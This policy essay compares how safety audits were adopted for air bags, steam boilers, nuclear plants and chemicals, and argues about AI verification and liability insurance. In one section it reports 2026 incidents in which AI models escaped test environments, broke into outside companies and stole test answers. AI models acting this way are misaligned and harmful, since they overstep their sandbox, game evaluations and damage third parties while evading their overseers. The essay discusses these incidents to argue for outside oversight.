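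The carmakers' most important objection was the danger to children. Ford's tests in 1969 had shown that an air bag could hit a standing child with potentially fatal force. Manufacturers later said several times that they had solutions, but in 1986 Ford still listed this among its unsolved problems. Passenger air bags became common in the 1990s anyway. A 1996 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which had campaigned for air bags, found that in cars with passenger air bags, 33% more children under ten died in frontal crashes than expected. By June 1998, air bags had killed 61 infants and children, most of them unrestrained or in rear-facing seats, and 44 adults.

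The official test was partly to blame for deaths caused by air bags. It required air bags to protect an unbelted adult man in a 30 mph crash, so they inflated with great force. Regulators allowed gentler air bags from the 1998 model year, and safety campaigns urged parents to put children in the back seat. Deaths caused by air bags fell from 53 in 1997 to 6 in 2002.

Ford's warning was therefore correct, but two decades of delay did not fix the problem. Adams was too impatient to wait for Coleman's trial, and so lost a chance to discover the problem while fewer cars were on the road. Advocates could also be slow to admit the danger. When carmakers asked in 1992 for a label warning that air bags could kill people sitting too close to the steering wheel, the Insurance Institute opposed it. For AI, this history supports trial audits with published results and a willingness to change tests that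 do harm.

### Steam boilers

Steam boilers powered American riverboats and factories in the nineteenth century and often exploded. Boat owners argued that inspections interfered with their property and that self-interest already made them careful. Engineers disagreed about why boilers burst. Congress passed a weak inspection law for steamboats in 1838 and a much stricter one in 1852, but neither covered boilers on land.

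In 1866, a year after an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut. It sold regular inspections along with insurance and could refuse to cover a boiler it thought unsafe. Because the company had to pay for the damage if its inspector missed a crack, it had a much stronger reason to look carefully than an auditor that risks only its reputation.

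But nobody had to buy a policy, and boilers kept exploding for decades. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state introduced detailed boiler rules two years later. Other states began writing their own, and manufacturers had reason to want a common standard because a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one in 1915, and states gradually adopted it. AI developers who complain about differing state laws have a similar reason to accept a national audit standard, provided it isn't just a way to remove the state rules.

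### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson hadn't reached Three Mile Island. Many operators had assumed that a plant was safe enough if it met the government's rules.

Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as President Carter's commission on the accident had recommended. Fertel (2009), in *Statement for the Record*, told the Senate that INPO's inspectors spent two weeks at every plant every two years and reported to the chief executive of the company that ran it. Fertel also said that all the chief executives met in private once a year and openly discussed which plants were doing well and which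 badly.

Operators cooperated because an accident at one plant could hurt all of them. It could turn the public against nuclear power, lead regulators to restrict every reactor, or cost the other owners money directly. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, insurers in 2009 covered the first $300 million of damage to the public from an accident. The owners of all 104 reactors had to share any further damage, up to $100.6 million per reactor, or about $10.5 billion in total. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about government inspectors, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact". A company with four reactors could owe $402 million for an accident at another company's plant.

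Poor inspection results also raised a company's insurance costs. INPO shared its assessments with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own, which used them in setting each company's insurance rating. Operators couldn't go uninsured, because the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site. It added that rule after Three Mile Island, where the cleanup cost about $1 billion. Devanney says a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

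Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell almost tenfold over about two decades. Fertel, who ran the nuclear industry's lobbying group, gave much of the credit to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but the government had also stationed at least two inspectors at each plant and demanded better training. INPO's plant reports are confidential, so people who live near a reactor can't use them to judge its safety.

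Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Its co-chairman said any such body would have to work alongside strong federal regulation. Oil companies, like AI developers, compete with one another, whereas many nuclear operators had a regional monopoly and could share what they knew without helping a rival.

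### Chemicals and Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry worsened, and in 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to follow ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets, assessed their own progress and faced no outside inspection. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistent violations, but it never did in the programme's first decade.

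*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. The study used federal records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. It weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they did not improve faster. In some analyses they improved significantly more slowly, but this result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox thought some members were using the programme as cover, but acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more honestly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so companies were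 capable of improving. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

King and Lenox suggested that such programmes need penalties and well-informed outsiders to check compliance. INPO had both, and it had twice passed its findings on a plant to the government, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

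Responsible Care eventually changed. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* credits the research with helping bring about the reforms, though King taught at the school. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also made chemical plant security an urgent political issue. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable".

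Like the early version of Responsible Care, the White House accord on AI has no penalties, but it calls for each company to hire an outside auditor.

### Comparing the four industries

| Industry | Main objection | Length of delay | What ended the resistance | Who inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Air bags cost too much, weren't ready and wouldn't sell | 22 years, from the 1969 proposal to the 1991 law | A lawsuit by insurers, a phased rule, then customer demand | Manufacturers certified their own cars; the regulator tested a sample |
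| Boilers on land | Inspection interfered with private property | About 40 years, from the first specialist insurer to the Massachusetts rules | Deadly explosions, state laws and the wish for one standard | Insurers and state inspectors |
| Nuclear power | Meeting the government's rules was enough | Nine months after the accident | Shared liability, and fear of what another accident would do to every operator | INPO and the government |
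| Chemicals | Companies should improve at their own pace | About 13 years, from the 1989 programme to outside verification | Criticism of the results, and fear of terrorism | Nobody from outside at first; later, third-party auditors |

Nuclear operators accepted safety standards fastest, and they were the only group that had to pay for one another's accidents. A disaster alone was not enough to bring in inspections. Bhopal killed far more people than Three Mile Island, but the programme the chemical industry set up in response had no inspectors.

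These cases are a selected sample, so they can't show how often resistance to a safety standard turns out to be mistaken. People remember air bags and boiler codes because those standards succeeded. They are less likely to remember an industry that defeated a pointless rule, or one that is still resisting a good one. One counterexample is the ignition interlock, a safety requirement that the government adopted without evidence and Congress abolished after public complaints. A history of disasters followed by reform also doesn't show that AI will have a disaster, or that reform would follow.

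### Pressures on AI developers in 2026

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. A contractor had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*).

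Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public learned of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Their argument is convincing for Anthropic's incidents but less so for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed the intrusion and could have reported it. Both writers are also advocates. Freedman runs Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, and Hadfield helped develop the idea of licensed private regulators.

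The incidents have made outside checks easier to defend politically, but AI developers still do not share liability the way nuclear operators did. When one company's model attacks a third party, its rivals owe nothing and may gain customers.

Insurers have begun to exert some pressure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American market, introduced optional wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies. A business that loses this cover may ask its AI supplier to promise to pay for such harms or to provide evidence that the product is safe. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to carefully audited and untested models, so it gives developers little reason to pay for an audit.

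Certification could let insurers tell the two apart. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1, which outside auditors use to test them, an approach close to what the Hartford company did with boilers. The scheme mainly covers harms that would worry a business customer, such as an agent leaking data or giving false information. Certifying a customer service agent reveals little about whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

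Large customers can also require audits without waiting for a law. Many companies won't buy software until the supplier produces a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines the supplier's security controls. The US government requires an outside security assessment for most cloud services it buys. In the mid-1980s it also ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's air bags, which gave Ford a first market for them and produced early evidence from real crashes. A government that buys AI could similarly ask for a compliance audit of the developer. It would have to be willing to reject the best model if the developer refused, which is difficult when only a few companies make comparable models.

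Investors want to know about risks that could destroy a company's value, but they also gain when the company launches early, and they can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, at least $900 billion of the loss would fall on other people.

### Compulsory insurance in place of auditors chosen by developers

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because the FRONTIER Act and similar plans let developers choose their own verifier. Connecticut is already trying out independent verification organisations. Its 2026 law lets a state department approve up to five, and their certificates will help developers in court but won't fully protect them from liability.

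A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but the insurer would lose money if it was too lenient. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover, and an inspector finds a fault that raises the yearly chance of a total loss from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the insurer ignores the fault, its expected loss rises from $10 million to $50 million a year. It can demand a repair, charge more or refuse to renew the policy. A developer that no insurer will cover can't legally operate.

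The main objection is that insurers can't yet price rare and extreme losses. They know what to charge for car insurance because millions of drivers crash every year. If twelve AI developers operated for ten years without a catastrophe, insurers would have 120 years of experience to work from. Even if each year carried the same risk, they could be 95% confident only that the yearly risk per developer was below about 2.5%. The fair annual premium for $10 billion of cover could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $250 million. The risk would also change with each new model, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

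Freedman and Hadfield expect licensed verifiers to give insurers a trusted independent basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, which they say insurers lack. On this view, verification has to come before insurance.

Insurers don't always price safety well, even when they have plenty of data. In the late 1980s, many American car insurers gave the same discount for automatic belts as for air bags. They also didn't distinguish between detachable and non-detachable belts, despite strong evidence that people used the detachable ones much less. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do less to prevent harm than their supporters expect. An AI insurer might find it cheaper to cap its payments and raise its prices than to hire people who understand frontier models.

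Nuclear power's insurance system is a partial model for AI. When the Price-Anderson Act passed in 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress later replaced most of that promise with a system in which all operators pay after an accident at any one reactor, so nobody has to guess the right premium in advance. If twelve AI developers each had to contribute up to $1 billion after a disaster at any one of them, each would have a strong reason to want the others inspected. Smaller developers could pledge less, in proportion to their revenue.

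The inspectors would have to be independent of every developer in the pool. The Price-Anderson Act limits how much the nuclear industry has to pay, and AI developers would probably ask for a similar limit. A $12 billion pool could pay for an accident as large as a major industrial disaster, but it would cover only about 1% of a $1 trillion loss.
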